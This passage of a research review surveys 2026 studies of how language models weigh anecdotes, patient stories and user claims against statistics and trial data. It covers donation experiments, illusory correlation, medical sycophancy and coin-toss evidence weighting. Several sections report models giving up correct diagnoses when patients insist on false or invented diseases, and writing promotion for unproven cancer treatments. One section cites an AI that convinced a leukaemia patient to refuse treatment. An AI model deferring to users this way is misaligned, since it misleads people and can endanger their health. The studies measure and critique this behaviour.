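Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, adapted these experiments for 16 language models and collected 51,955 answers across ten experiments. In the basic experiment, the model read about either one child (Rokia or a similar named child) or the millions of people facing hunger in several African countries. It then chose how many whole dollars of an imaginary $5 to give to Save the Children. The models gave an average of $4.06 after reading about a named child and $3.79 after reading the statistics.

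Raiyan reports the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual donations:

d = (4.06 − 3.79) / 1.22 = 0.22

If donations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.22 would mean that about 59% of the donations to a named child were larger than the average donation to the statistical group. With no effect, the share would be 50%. Lee and Feeley's d for people was about 0.10.

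The pooled figure may be too high. Raiyan ran the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The effect was 0.24 at temperature 0 but only 0.10 at 0.7, the setting used for three-quarters of the answers.

The average also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
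| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

A large d doesn't always mean a large difference in money. Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost exactly $3 every time, so a five-cent gap produced a d of −0.30.

Raiyan attributes the high values to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests and give answers people like, and the negative values to training in reasoning. Some evidence supports the first claim, since Llama 3 70B had a d of 0.47 without instruction tuning and 1.38 with it. The claim about reasoning is harder to accept, because GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reason before they answer and both strongly preferred the named child. For two of the most extreme models, d changed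 sign with the temperature. Between temperatures 0 and 0.7, GPT-OSS-120B went from −0.39 to 2.64, and GPT-5.2 went from 0.44 to −1.57.

### Step-by-step reasoning and donations

Small and colleagues found that doing arithmetic beforehand made people give less to Rokia. Raiyan expected that asking models to reason step by step would do the same, but it had the opposite effect.

| Instruction before answering | Named child | Statistics | d |
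|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step about the donation's impact | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about how the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more sympathetic, but didn't analyse the written reasoning to check. The wording of the appeals could also explain the result. The appeal for Rokia says a gift will change her life for the better and the charity will help to feed and educate her. The other appeal says only that donations will help relieve the food crisis, and describes its enormous size. The step-by-step instruction asked models to consider the impact of the donation and the most effective use of the money, and a model that did so could reasonably have found more to say for Rokia.

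Warning models about the effect didn't help. They could describe it correctly 94.5% of the time, but after reading an explanation of it they gave the named child as much as before and cut donations to the statistical group by 18 cents. The instruction to think about lives saved per dollar removed the gap by raising donations to the statistical group by 40 cents, without reducing donations to the named child.

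A donation expresses a preference about whom to help, so none of this shows that a model misjudges frequencies. A model could correctly report how many people in Ethiopia need food and still direct the donation to one child. Jenni and Loewenstein cite some scholars who call this preference irrational and others who praise it as humanizing. A charity that uses a model to rank grant applications has good reason to worry about a d of 1.56, but someone who asks the same model how common a side effect is can't conclude anything from that figure.

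### Counting statements instead of comparing rates

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing belief. They looked for illusory correlation, which means seeing a link between a group and a trait when the data contain none. In one task, nine models and about 100 people read 39 short statements about animals in two groups, such as a squirrel sharing his winter nuts or a skunk stealing a berry. The larger group had 18 good deeds and 8 bad or indifferent ones, and the smaller group had 9 good deeds and 4 bad or indifferent ones. Participants then chose which group they would like a teammate from.

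Both groups have the same rate of good deeds, 69.2% (18/26 and 9/13). People chose the smaller group 46% of the time, close to even, while the models chose it 15% of the time on average. In a similar task about investing in one of two companies, the figures were 40% for people and 31% for models.

The preference might have come from the names of the groups or from particular animals, so the researchers ran controls with four of the models. One control gave both groups 9 good deeds and 4 bad ones. Another kept the size difference but lowered the larger group's share of good deeds, with 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones (66.7%) against 9 and 4 (69.2%). The table shows how often each model chose the smaller group or, when the groups were equal, the one that was originally smaller.

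| Model | Same rate, unequal size | Same rate, equal size | Larger group has the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 41% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 52% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 48% | 35% |

Most of the preference disappeared when the groups were the same size, so the number of statements was the main cause. The models could also use rates when the sizes were equal. With 13 statements for each group, they usually preferred the group with 9 good deeds to the group with 7.

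Mai and colleagues treat any preference for the larger group as an error, but it can be the right choice. Suppose that before reading anything, you expect half of an animal's deeds to be good, and that this expectation is worth 10 observations. The formula from the first section, (w·p + k)/(w + n), then gives these estimates for the original pair:

larger group: (10 × 0.5 + 18) / (10 + 26) = 23/36 = 63.9%

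smaller group: (10 × 0.5 + 9) / (10 + 13) = 14/23 = 60.9%

The larger group is the better bet because there is more evidence that it is above average. This can be true even if its rate of good deeds is lower. With 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones, the larger group's estimate is 21/34, or 61.8%, compared with 60.9% for the smaller group. If the initial expectation is worth fewer than about five observations, the smaller group has the higher estimate.

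The choices alone can't show whether a model was counting good deeds or sensibly allowing for small samples. Each model had to pick one group, so one that thought the larger group very slightly better could choose it every time. The written explanations make counting more likely, at least in the three small open models whose explanations the researchers analysed. In its explanations, DeepSeek often treated the quantity of information as a sign of quality, and in the investment task, 45% of Llama's reasoning consisted of adding up positive points. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking for a "general impression" of each group.

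Mai and colleagues also wrote a reminder for models to compare only proportions and ignore the number of statements. That would be a bad rule to teach, because a model following it would prefer a drug that had helped one patient out of one to a drug that had helped 95 out of 100. Asking the models to reason step by step, a milder correction, narrowed the gap between models and people from 31 to 20 percentage points in the animal task and from 9 to 6 in the investment task.

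### Repetition and coincidence

Counting statements works even worse when several repeat the same information. *Whose Facts Win?* found that models' preference for governments and newspapers over individuals could reverse when the prompt simply repeated the less credible source's claim. A model may therefore treat a rumour repeated in ten forum posts as reports from ten patients, although under the first section's correction for related reports, ten exact copies count as only one.

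Models can also read too much into a single coincidence. In another task from Mai and colleagues, you see a sudden rise in emails between your boss and a coworker, and the next day you miss a promotion. Participants rated how likely the coworker was to be connected with the decision, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". In a second story, three competing business owners visit the same guesthouse and then all raise their prices. The average rating across the two stories was 4.3 for people and 5.4 for models. GPT-5.2 gave 6.2. Its rating fell to 2.6 when the order of events argued against a connection and rose to 7.0 when records proved one, so it did respond to evidence. It is less clear whether 6.2 is too high, because the competitors' behavior is at least suspicious and the study includes no base rate for innocent visits.

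### Irrelevant detail in medical questions

A patient's story can also affect a model's answer without adding any medical evidence. In *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, Choudhury and Saha (2026) tested this with 300 multiple-choice cases, each written in three patient voices. The versions could differ in how formal, uncertain or distressed the patient sounded, or in whether the patient mentioned problems such as the cost of care, but the correct answer stayed the same. Three small models from the Qwen2.5 family answered every version under three different prompts, giving 8,100 answers.

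The largest model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got 56.3% of its answers right with a plain prompt. Sorting the cases by what happened across the three voices gives a fuller picture:

| Result across the three voices | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Right every time | 40.3% |
| Right in at least one voice and wrong in another | 32.0% |
| The same wrong answer every time | 17.0% |
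| Different wrong answers | 10.7% |

In about a third of cases, then, the model could find the right answer but lost it when the patient told the story differently.

One of the other prompts instructed the models to focus on clinical evidence and "ignore writing style or patient background unless clinically relevant". It didn't significantly improve accuracy for any of the three models. For the largest model, accuracy went from 56.3% to 56.2%, and the share of cases with both right and wrong answers went from 32.0% to 31.7%. For the smallest model, that share rose from 36.7% to 43.0%.

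The study doesn't establish that the patient's voice caused the changes. Small models often change an answer after any rewording, and Choudhury and Saha had no neutral paraphrase for comparison. No physician checked that the three versions were medically equivalent, either. Some differences might have mattered, since a patient who delayed care because of its cost may have more advanced disease.

Personal details don't always influence a model. In *Judge AI*, Posner (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal and varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strong the legal precedent was. The model's rulings followed the precedent and were largely unaffected by sympathy, making them more like those of law students than those of experienced judges. The model was right to disregard sympathy because it was legally irrelevant in that case.

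### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that gives a language model a statistic and a single anecdote about the same question, then measures how far the anecdote shifts the model's probability estimate.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, comes closest to testing how anecdotes influence models. Models estimated the probability of a statement about a scene before and after reading one more sentence. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Across 15 set-ups, the new sentence moved the probability in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the shift was 2 to 9 points smaller when the prompt introduced the sentence with "Someone said that" than when it presented the sentence as something the model had learned. But the prompts contained no opposing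 statistic. The test data also specify only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so they can't show whether a 29-point shift is too large.

Other studies have similar gaps. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7% of cases when the persuader used relevant facts and in 65.7% when it appealed to empathy, but this study also doesn't define how large the shift should be. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, 2026) examines how much the outcome of a past case sways a model, but it sets the case against written rules rather than a frequency.

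The study by Jaramillo and colleagues about Jamie's headaches suggests a better design, because anyone can calculate how much her story should matter. The researcher would invent a drug, so that the model couldn't remember anything about it, and state the result of a trial. The model would give the probability that the next patient will improve. In a separate conversation, it would receive the same trial result and an account of one patient whom the drug didn't help. The correct change depends on the size of the trial and on who the patient is:

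| Trial result | Patient in the story | Question | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 improved | Not in the trial | Will a new patient improve? | 83.3% | 76.9% | −6.4 |
| 900 of 1,000 improved | Not in the trial | Will a new patient improve? | 89.9% | 89.8% | −0.1 |
| 900 of 1,000 improved | Already in the trial | Will a new patient improve? | 89.9% | 89.9% | 0 |
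| 900 of 1,000 improved | The patient asking | Will the drug help me next time? | 90% | 45% | −45 |

The rows about a new patient use the same formula with a weak starting assumption (p = 0.5 and w = 2) and treat the patient in the story as a random draw. The last row assumes that patients respond so differently that the trial rate counts for only as much as one observation of the person asking (w = 1). The prompt would need to include data from patients treated more than once to justify that assumption.

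Each account would come in two versions, a one-line record and a vivid story containing the same medical facts. Any difference between their effects would be due to how the account is told, and a departure from the correct change would be an error in weighing. Stories of success would test whether the model overreacts to bad news in particular, and several retellings of one patient's story would test whether it counts each retelling as a new case. Li and colleagues have already set records of coin tosses against stated counts, which could serve as a version with no human interest.

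The last row of the table is essential. Without it, a model could score almost perfectly on the large trial by ignoring every anecdote, but ignoring them for the patient's own next dose would make its answer 45 points too high.

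## 2026: What models do with users' accounts of their own experience

A user's message to a chatbot often mixes things the user knows better than anyone with things they are poorly placed to know. The user with the blood-pressure tablet knows best when the cough began, how bad it is and whether it cleared when they stopped the tablet. They are much less reliable on whether the tablet caused it, and less reliable still on how many other patients cough. In the SAMSON trial, people who had given up statins correctly reported feeling worse on the tablets but were mostly wrong about the cause.

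Chatbots often get little information about a user's experience. For *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues collected 11,000 real health conversations from public chatbot logs. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, such as describing their problem, and 55% of the conversations had only one turn. The descriptions users do give may also mislead. *MedDialBench* (2026) is a test with simulated patients, some of whom invent symptoms, withhold facts or express themselves badly. One has a harmless form of vertigo but also reports slurred speech, which points towards a brief stroke-like attack.

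Someone who is reliable on one subject may not be reliable on another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models read about two villagers who forecast the level of a river. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave the better forecaster's new forecasts more credence, by 16 to 41 points out of 100. Five also gave more credence to that villager's natural explanations of other events, such as goat pens causing a summer fever, although skill at forecasting a river is little evidence of knowing about fevers. A model that did the same with a patient would treat an accurate description of a cough as a reason to believe the patient's theory of its cause.

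### Updating and giving in

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A model that changes its answer after hearing from the user isn't necessarily being sycophantic, because what the user says may be evidence.

Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that a patient's headaches are migraines, and the patient says they think so too. If 60% of people with migraines would believe this, compared with 30% of people with other headaches, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 33%. If the patient then repeats the belief more forcefully, the probability should stay at about 33%. If they add that they see flashing lights before each headache, the probability should rise again, because that is a new observation.

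Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate reasonable responses to an opinion from sycophancy by asking a model for the same probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed person's opinion, and with the user's own opinion. If the answers were 50%, 58% and 67%, the first 8 points could be reasonable and the other 9 would be sycophancy. They found sycophantic shifts in tasks such as predicting how a conversation will end or judging whether an action is moral. In models that normally changed their estimates too little, the extra shift sometimes made the answer more accurate by accident.

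The comparison works for those tasks because the user has no special knowledge. It would be too strict for symptoms, since a patient's statement about their own body should influence a model more than a stranger's would.

### Contradicting an answer

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to pressure that includes almost no personal testimony. They wrote a plausible false claim for each of 500 medical questions with known answers. The user making the claim was a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson, and offered no evidence, one fabricated article or a fabricated expert consensus. The claim came either in the first message or after the model had answered, and the model's instructions either included the verified answer or didn't. Five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) answered each question ten times in each of the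 48 resulting conditions, for 1.2 million trials in all.

The table shows how often the models gave in to the false claim.

| Support for the false claim | Claim in the first message | Claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One fabricated article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Fabricated expert consensus | 3.08% | 5.67% |
| All conditions | 2.53% | 6.99% |

Models gave in nearly three times as often when they had already answered correctly. Fabricated evidence made them more likely to give in at the start of a conversation and less likely later. Some models did not follow these averages. Qwen2.5-72B gave in more often after it had answered when the user cited one fake article (12.6%) than when the user cited nothing (7.9%). GPT-OSS-120B gave in less than 1% of the time in both settings.

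Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of two of the models. The share of reasoning that assessed the user and the evidence was 24% when fake sources appeared after an answer and 18% when they appeared at the start. A model can check a citation, but a contradiction without one may only lead it to re-examine its own answer. When more than 40% of a model's reasoning after a challenge was about its earlier answer, it gave in about 77% of the time. This doesn't show that reconsidering causes models to give in, since a model that is about to switch has to write about the answer it is abandoning.

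A patient can also change a model's answer without making any claim. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had nine models diagnose 1,391 written cases, reworded in the first person. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses, then updated the list after each of three further messages from a simulated patient, who added no new symptoms. Some patients insisted on a particular diagnosis. Others only expressed doubt, and a control group asked practical questions. Averaging the nine models' results gives these rates:

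| What the patient does | Model's leading diagnosis changes |
|---|---|
| Names a plausible but wrong disease | 53% |
| Names a real but unrelated disease | 39% |
| Blames an unrelated organ | 43% |
| Names an invented disease | 36% |
| Expresses doubt without naming anything | 65% |
| Asks practical questions | 16% |

A patient's vague feeling that something is wrong with a diagnosis is very weak evidence, yet it led models to change more diagnoses than any specific belief did, possibly because a model can satisfy a vague doubt with any other diagnosis on its list. High confidence reduced these changes but didn't prevent them. Among diagnoses it had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 42% when the patient expressed doubt, compared with 7% when the patient asked practical questions.

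Conversation doesn't always make models less reliable. Ping and colleagues note that an earlier medical study, SycEval, found more sycophancy when the false claim came in the first message. The cancer study described below also found fewer unsafe answers in continuous conversations than in separate messages. In Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment, the practical questions changed few diagnoses in most models, so disagreement was a greater danger there than the length of the conversation.

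### What the user claims

In Manoranjan and colleagues' study, the patients' false beliefs ranged from a plausible alternative diagnosis to a disease that doesn't exist, such as "Avernex syndrome". A model that weighed the belief against the symptoms should sometimes move towards a plausible diagnosis but never towards an invented one. On average, models made the patient's belief their leading diagnosis in 32% of conversations when it was plausible, and in 23% across all the false beliefs that named a disease.

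The newest models did much better than the average. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 10.7% of the plausible wrong beliefs and none of the invented diseases, and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted 15.7% and 2.8%. Gemma-3-27B, an older open model, accepted the invented disease half the time. But these rates understate the harm, because models often switched to a third diagnosis. On cases from a medical licensing exam, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% after the user insisted on a plausible wrong disease in three messages. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, so these figures may not apply to chatbots that reason before replying.

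The most persuasive of the four kinds of insistent patient described years of dismissal by doctors and said things like "I know statistically but my case is different". Models adopted this patient's belief 43% of the time, compared with 13 to 22% for the other three. Manoranjan and colleagues relate this to Joe Riley, a man with leukaemia who refused treatment in 2025 after an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication. He later died of his cancer.

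A long history of failed diagnoses can be a good reason to consider a rare disease more likely. Suppose 2% of patients with certain symptoms have a rare disease, and such a history is five times as common among them as among the others. The history then raises the probability to about 9%, enough to put rare diseases on the list of possible diagnoses but not at the top. It also supports rare diseases in general, not the one the patient names, and certainly not an invented one.

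Models in Ping and colleagues' experiment gave in most often on questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, where a user's experience has least to add. They gave in on 16.6% of trials with these questions, compared with 1.8 to 5.5% in the other categories. They still gave in on 13.7% when their instructions included the verified answer. Only 45 of the 500 questions were of this kind, so a few very difficult ones could have had a large effect.

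The user's stated profession mattered too. After answering correctly, models gave in to 9.0% of challenges from physicians, 8.2% from medical students, 5.8% from nurses and 5.1% from laypeople. Giving a physician's word more weight is sensible when nothing else settles the question, but it is harder to see why a medical student should be more convincing than a nurse.

### A friend's recovery from cancer

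Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, tested how models respond to second-hand accounts of cancer treatment. They wrote a five-message script for each of 15 standard treatments and 15 unproven ones, such as colloidal silver. The second message said that a friend's cancer had improved, or worsened, after the treatment. Later messages asked the model to confirm a decision and to write promotional content. The researchers sent the script either as one conversation or as five separate messages. They tested 14 models between March and September 2025 and analysed 1,272 sets of answers.

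Another model rated 14.4% of the answers unsafe when the user promoted an unproven treatment or doubted a standard one, and 5.1% when the user's view fitted the evidence. The increase was clear for unproven treatments, from 1.6% when the user doubted them to 15.4% when the user promoted them. For standard treatments it was smaller, from 8.7% when the user supported them to 13.4% when the user doubted them, and could have been due to chance.

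These rates are a weaker measure of how models weigh testimony than they appear, because about 95% of the conversations with a critical failure involved writing promotional content. A model can write an advertisement for a treatment that it would rate as worthless if asked. The continuous conversations had a lower unsafe rate (5.2%) than the separate messages (14.7%), but some of the separate messages made little sense alone, such as one thanking the model for advice it had never given.

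The more relevant score is for how models handled the friend's story. They earned one point for giving at least two reasons why such stories are unreliable, such as other treatments the friend was having. They averaged 0.83 when the user's view conflicted with the evidence and 0.61 when it agreed with it, so they questioned a story less when the evidence supported its conclusion.

This is partly justified. Suppose a tumour shrinks in 50% of patients on chemotherapy and in 2% without it. Under the same assumptions as before, the formula 1 − 1/RR implies that chemotherapy caused the shrinkage in at least 96% of the treated patients whose tumours shrank. For a useless treatment, the lower limit is zero. A friend who credits chemotherapy is therefore more likely to be right than one who credits colloidal silver. But the same reasoning doesn't justify accepting that colloidal silver made a friend's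 cancer worse, since cancers often worsen anyway.

### Allowing for the speaker

A model also has to allow for how a person tells their story. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, received the facts of each post in stages. In one version the models only read the facts, and in the other they replied to a simulated poster who told them the same facts in conversation.

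Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they talked to the poster. The difference was greatest early on, when the facts were still ambiguous, and it shrank in the larger models as more evidence arrived. Conversation made the final verdicts less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster wasn't. For most models, average accuracy changed little, so conversation mainly shifted their verdicts in the poster's favour. It is hard to tell whether this shift came from the simulator's rewording of the facts or from the models' own sympathetic replies, which stayed in the conversation.

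The posters' style had little effect on the final verdicts, but in the replies, posters who blamed themselves got more reassurance and posters who defended themselves got more sympathy at the other person's expense. A separate model judged many of these comments unwarranted by the facts so far, including 72% of those made to defensive posters.

In medicine, recognising how a patient tends to describe symptoms can change how strongly the same words count as evidence. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain kind of pain need emergency care. A careful patient says "worst pain ever" in 60% of emergencies and 3% of other cases, so hearing it raises the probability of an emergency to 69%. A patient who exaggerates says it in 90% of emergencies and 60% of other cases, so hearing it raises the probability only to 14%.

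Samanta and colleagues tested this with 100 medical cases and simulated patients who reported accurately, exaggerated, played down their symptoms or fixed on a diagnosis they had found themselves. The best models eventually gave about 80% probability to the patient's true reporting style. They didn't reliably use this inference when judging how urgent the case was, although several did better when the prompt stated the style they had inferred. Even with patients who reported accurately, five of the seven models gave the correct urgency level a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower in conversation than when they read the symptoms.

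### True reports that models dismiss

A model can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true, informative report because it conflicts with a guideline or an average, but the evidence for this is much weaker. None of these medical experiments tests whether a model gives enough weight to a patient's own observation, such as a cough that returned each time they restarted a tablet.

The most direct evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models questions about facts, misconceptions and mathematics. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When it answered wrongly, it received text supporting the right answer, either as a reference note or after the words "I think".

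| Model | Gives up a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it when the user claims the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The same model could therefore give in to a user who was wrong and then make too little use of what a correct user said. But part of the drop in the last column is reasonable, since "I think" signals doubt and a reference note usually deserves more trust than an unsupported claim. The drop averaged 27 percentage points in a fact-checking task, where the source matters, and 10 points for mathematics problems, where the note contained worked reasoning that a model could check. The mathematics drop is better evidence of an error, but it is hard to generalise from because it was 24 points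 in Gemma and only 2 in Llama 3.1.

Training against sycophancy can make models too resistant to correct suggestions from users. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), when users offered a correct answer with the words "I am not sure", models trained this way accepted it only 27 to 47% of the time.

Manoranjan and colleagues also included patients who believed in the correct diagnosis. On the exam cases, these patients moved Claude Sonnet 5 from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 6.7% of conversations, and Llama-3.1-8B in 51.9%. Those were roughly 17% and 73% of the conversations in which each model was wrong at first. Claude Sonnet 5, which best resisted false beliefs, was thus also slow to accept true ones. That isn't clearly a fault, because the patients offered a belief and no new symptoms. Llama's higher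 rate isn't a good sign either, since it adopted correct beliefs only 5 percentage points more often than plausible wrong ones.

Models may also lose facts that a patient has reported. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) retold 1,000 exam cases in a clinical voice and in two patient voices, one shaped by money and work troubles and the other by family and tradition. Twelve open models gave 26% more wrong answers in the patient voices. In one case, a patient with dementia said that they did not see "phantoms or spirits", but most of the models chose a form of dementia known for visual hallucinations instead of the one the patient had.

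This is a misreading, not a judgment that the patient is unreliable. The patient versions were also more than twice as long and often added medical details, so voice may not explain the whole difference. But in 84 cases where one of the patient versions included the full original text, accuracy was still 6.8 percentage points lower than with the clinical version. A doctor's notes can also introduce doubt about a patient. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that stigmatizing language in notes skews models' decisions, and it counts wording that implies a patient is exaggerating or untruthful as one form of such language.

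Telling models to ignore the patient's voice removed only 14% of the gap that Singh and colleagues found. In the 11 models that could rewrite the account as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary alone, doing so roughly halved the gap, from 9.8 to 4.7 percentage points. The rewriting sometimes added plausible details that the patient had never mentioned.

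## 2026: Measuring how much evidence a model's belief is worth

When a conversation grows too long for a model to read in full, an assistant often replaces the older part with a summary. A patient's reports of headaches on 16 of 64 evenings might become "has headaches on about a quarter of evenings". If someone asks today how common the headaches are, the summary leads to the same answer as the full reports. It may lead to a different answer next month, after new reports arrive, because it omits the number of evenings, which determines how much those reports should change the estimate.

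### Content and weight

A belief's content is what it predicts now. Its evidence weight is the number of new observations it is worth. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a coin's bias and then sees k heads in n tosses. The probability that the next toss is heads is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the first section's pooled estimate with p = 0.5 and w = 2. One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so do 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is a head, the first belief rises to 60% but the second only to 51%. The two beliefs had the same content, and nobody could have told them apart without new evidence. (Griffin and Tversky's distinction between strength and weight in human judgment is closely related.)

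In a November 2026 study, Li and colleagues measured the weight of language models' beliefs. They told each model that a coin had a fixed but unknown chance of heads. Some prompts then listed up to 64 tosses in order, which the researchers call a record. Others gave a summary, with only the number of heads and tails. The order of the tosses is irrelevant, so both forms should produce the same belief and the same resistance to new evidence.

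The researchers next added sixteen new tosses, with either 4 or 12 heads, and asked for an estimate. One version of the question asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and the other asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The correct answers after 64 old tosses are:

| | 4 heads in 16 new tosses | 12 heads in 16 new tosses |
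|---|---|---|
| 16 heads in 64 old tosses | 25.6% | 35.4% |
| 48 heads in 64 old tosses | 64.6% | 74.4% |

Changing the old tosses from 25% to 75% heads moves the answer by 39 percentage points. The same change in the new tosses moves it by 9.8 points, a quarter as much, because there are a quarter as many of them. To get the weight from a model's answers, Li and colleagues fitted the line

answer = c + a·π + S·κ

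where π is the share of heads in the old tosses, κ is the share in the new ones and c is a constant. The slope a measures how strongly the answer still depends on the old evidence, and S how strongly it depends on the new. With m new tosses, the weight is

w = m·a / S

For the correct answers, a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, so w = 16 × 0.78 / 0.195 = 64. When Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model in the study, received a summary of 64 tosses and the question about the next 100, a was 0.23 and S was 0.42. That gives w = 16 × 0.23 / 0.42, or about 9, which means the model gave 64 tosses the weight that about nine should get. Because w depends on the ratio of a to S, a model isn't penalised for pulling all its answers towards 50%, which shrinks both by the same factor.

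### What 64 tosses were worth

The study covered nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Every figure in this table should be 64.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
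| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models treated records as worth 20 to 53 tosses and summaries as worth 9 to 151. They all gave records too little weight, but they gave summaries sometimes too little and sometimes too much. Llama's weight for the summary seemed nearly correct at 65 tosses, but it fell to 22 when the question was about the next toss. Larger models did no better, with weights off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest and 2.1 in the six smaller ones.

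Some of these weights are averages of very different answers. After a summary and sixteen new tosses, 74% of Qwen3-235B's answers to the question about 100 tosses repeated the summary's proportion without adjusting for the new tosses. Others pooled the two sets correctly, so the average weight of 100 describes neither kind of answer well.

Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that needs no fitted line. They took records and summaries of 64 tosses for which a model gave nearly the same estimate, then added the same new tosses to both. Of the six models they ran themselves, four changed their estimates 1.6 to 2.2 times as much when starting from the summary as when starting from the record. Qwen3.8-27B changed its estimate 2.5 times as much when starting from the record. Only Qwen3-32B changed its estimate equally in both cases, and only when asked the next-toss question.

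### Why the form of the evidence matters

Li and colleagues propose that a model looks back at the text each time it answers, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence, and that the weight it gives the evidence depends on what it retrieves from the text. A summary includes the total, 64, but a model that answers immediately may use only the proportion.

Two experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers let Llama process a full record of 64 tosses, then blocked it from looking back at the first 48. The record's influence on its prediction fell to 34% of what it had been and its weight to 29%, although the model had processed the later tosses while it could still look back at the earlier ones. In the other, they altered a model's internal activity so that it predicted heads as often as it would after a record with many heads. This artificial belief had no text behind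 it for the model to look back at. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses erased at least three-quarters of the belief, while a neutral passage of the same length left it intact. But in Qwen3.8-27B the artificial belief lasted about as well as a real one, so the explanation may not hold for every design. The researchers had also fixed seven predictions before testing three of the models. The predictions about what affects the weight held in five of six cases, but those about exactly how it varies held in only three of eight.

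Layout mattered too. When the sixteen new tosses were on the same line as the old record, they barely changed the models' predictions of the next toss. On a new line, they had two to four times as much influence as they should have.

### Writing the counts out first

When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, the differences almost disappeared. A record or a summary of 64 tosses was then worth 58 to 67 tosses. In at least 94% of cases, the models wrote down the old and new counts, added them and calculated one proportion from the total.

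The remaining errors were mostly in counting. One model counted 26 heads in a record that had 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. A miscount like this slightly changes the content of a belief but leaves its weight about right. When models saw a record of 64 tosses, 64 to 79% of their answers matched the true counts, compared with 94 to 99% when they saw a summary. Counting was also slow, with models writing 2.3 to 2.8 times as much text for records as for summaries. One model typically wrote more than 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer.

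Commercial models did better. Gemini 4 Argon gave both records and summaries a weight of 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both 66, though its reasoning can't be switched off and it reasoned at least a little on nearly every question. GPT-6 Sol gave records 67 to 72 but summaries only 39 to 49. The large errors therefore occur in open-weight models answering without reasoning, at least for coins and records this short. No one has measured how much weight any of these models gives to 64 evenings of headaches described in ordinary sentences.

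### A rate without a count

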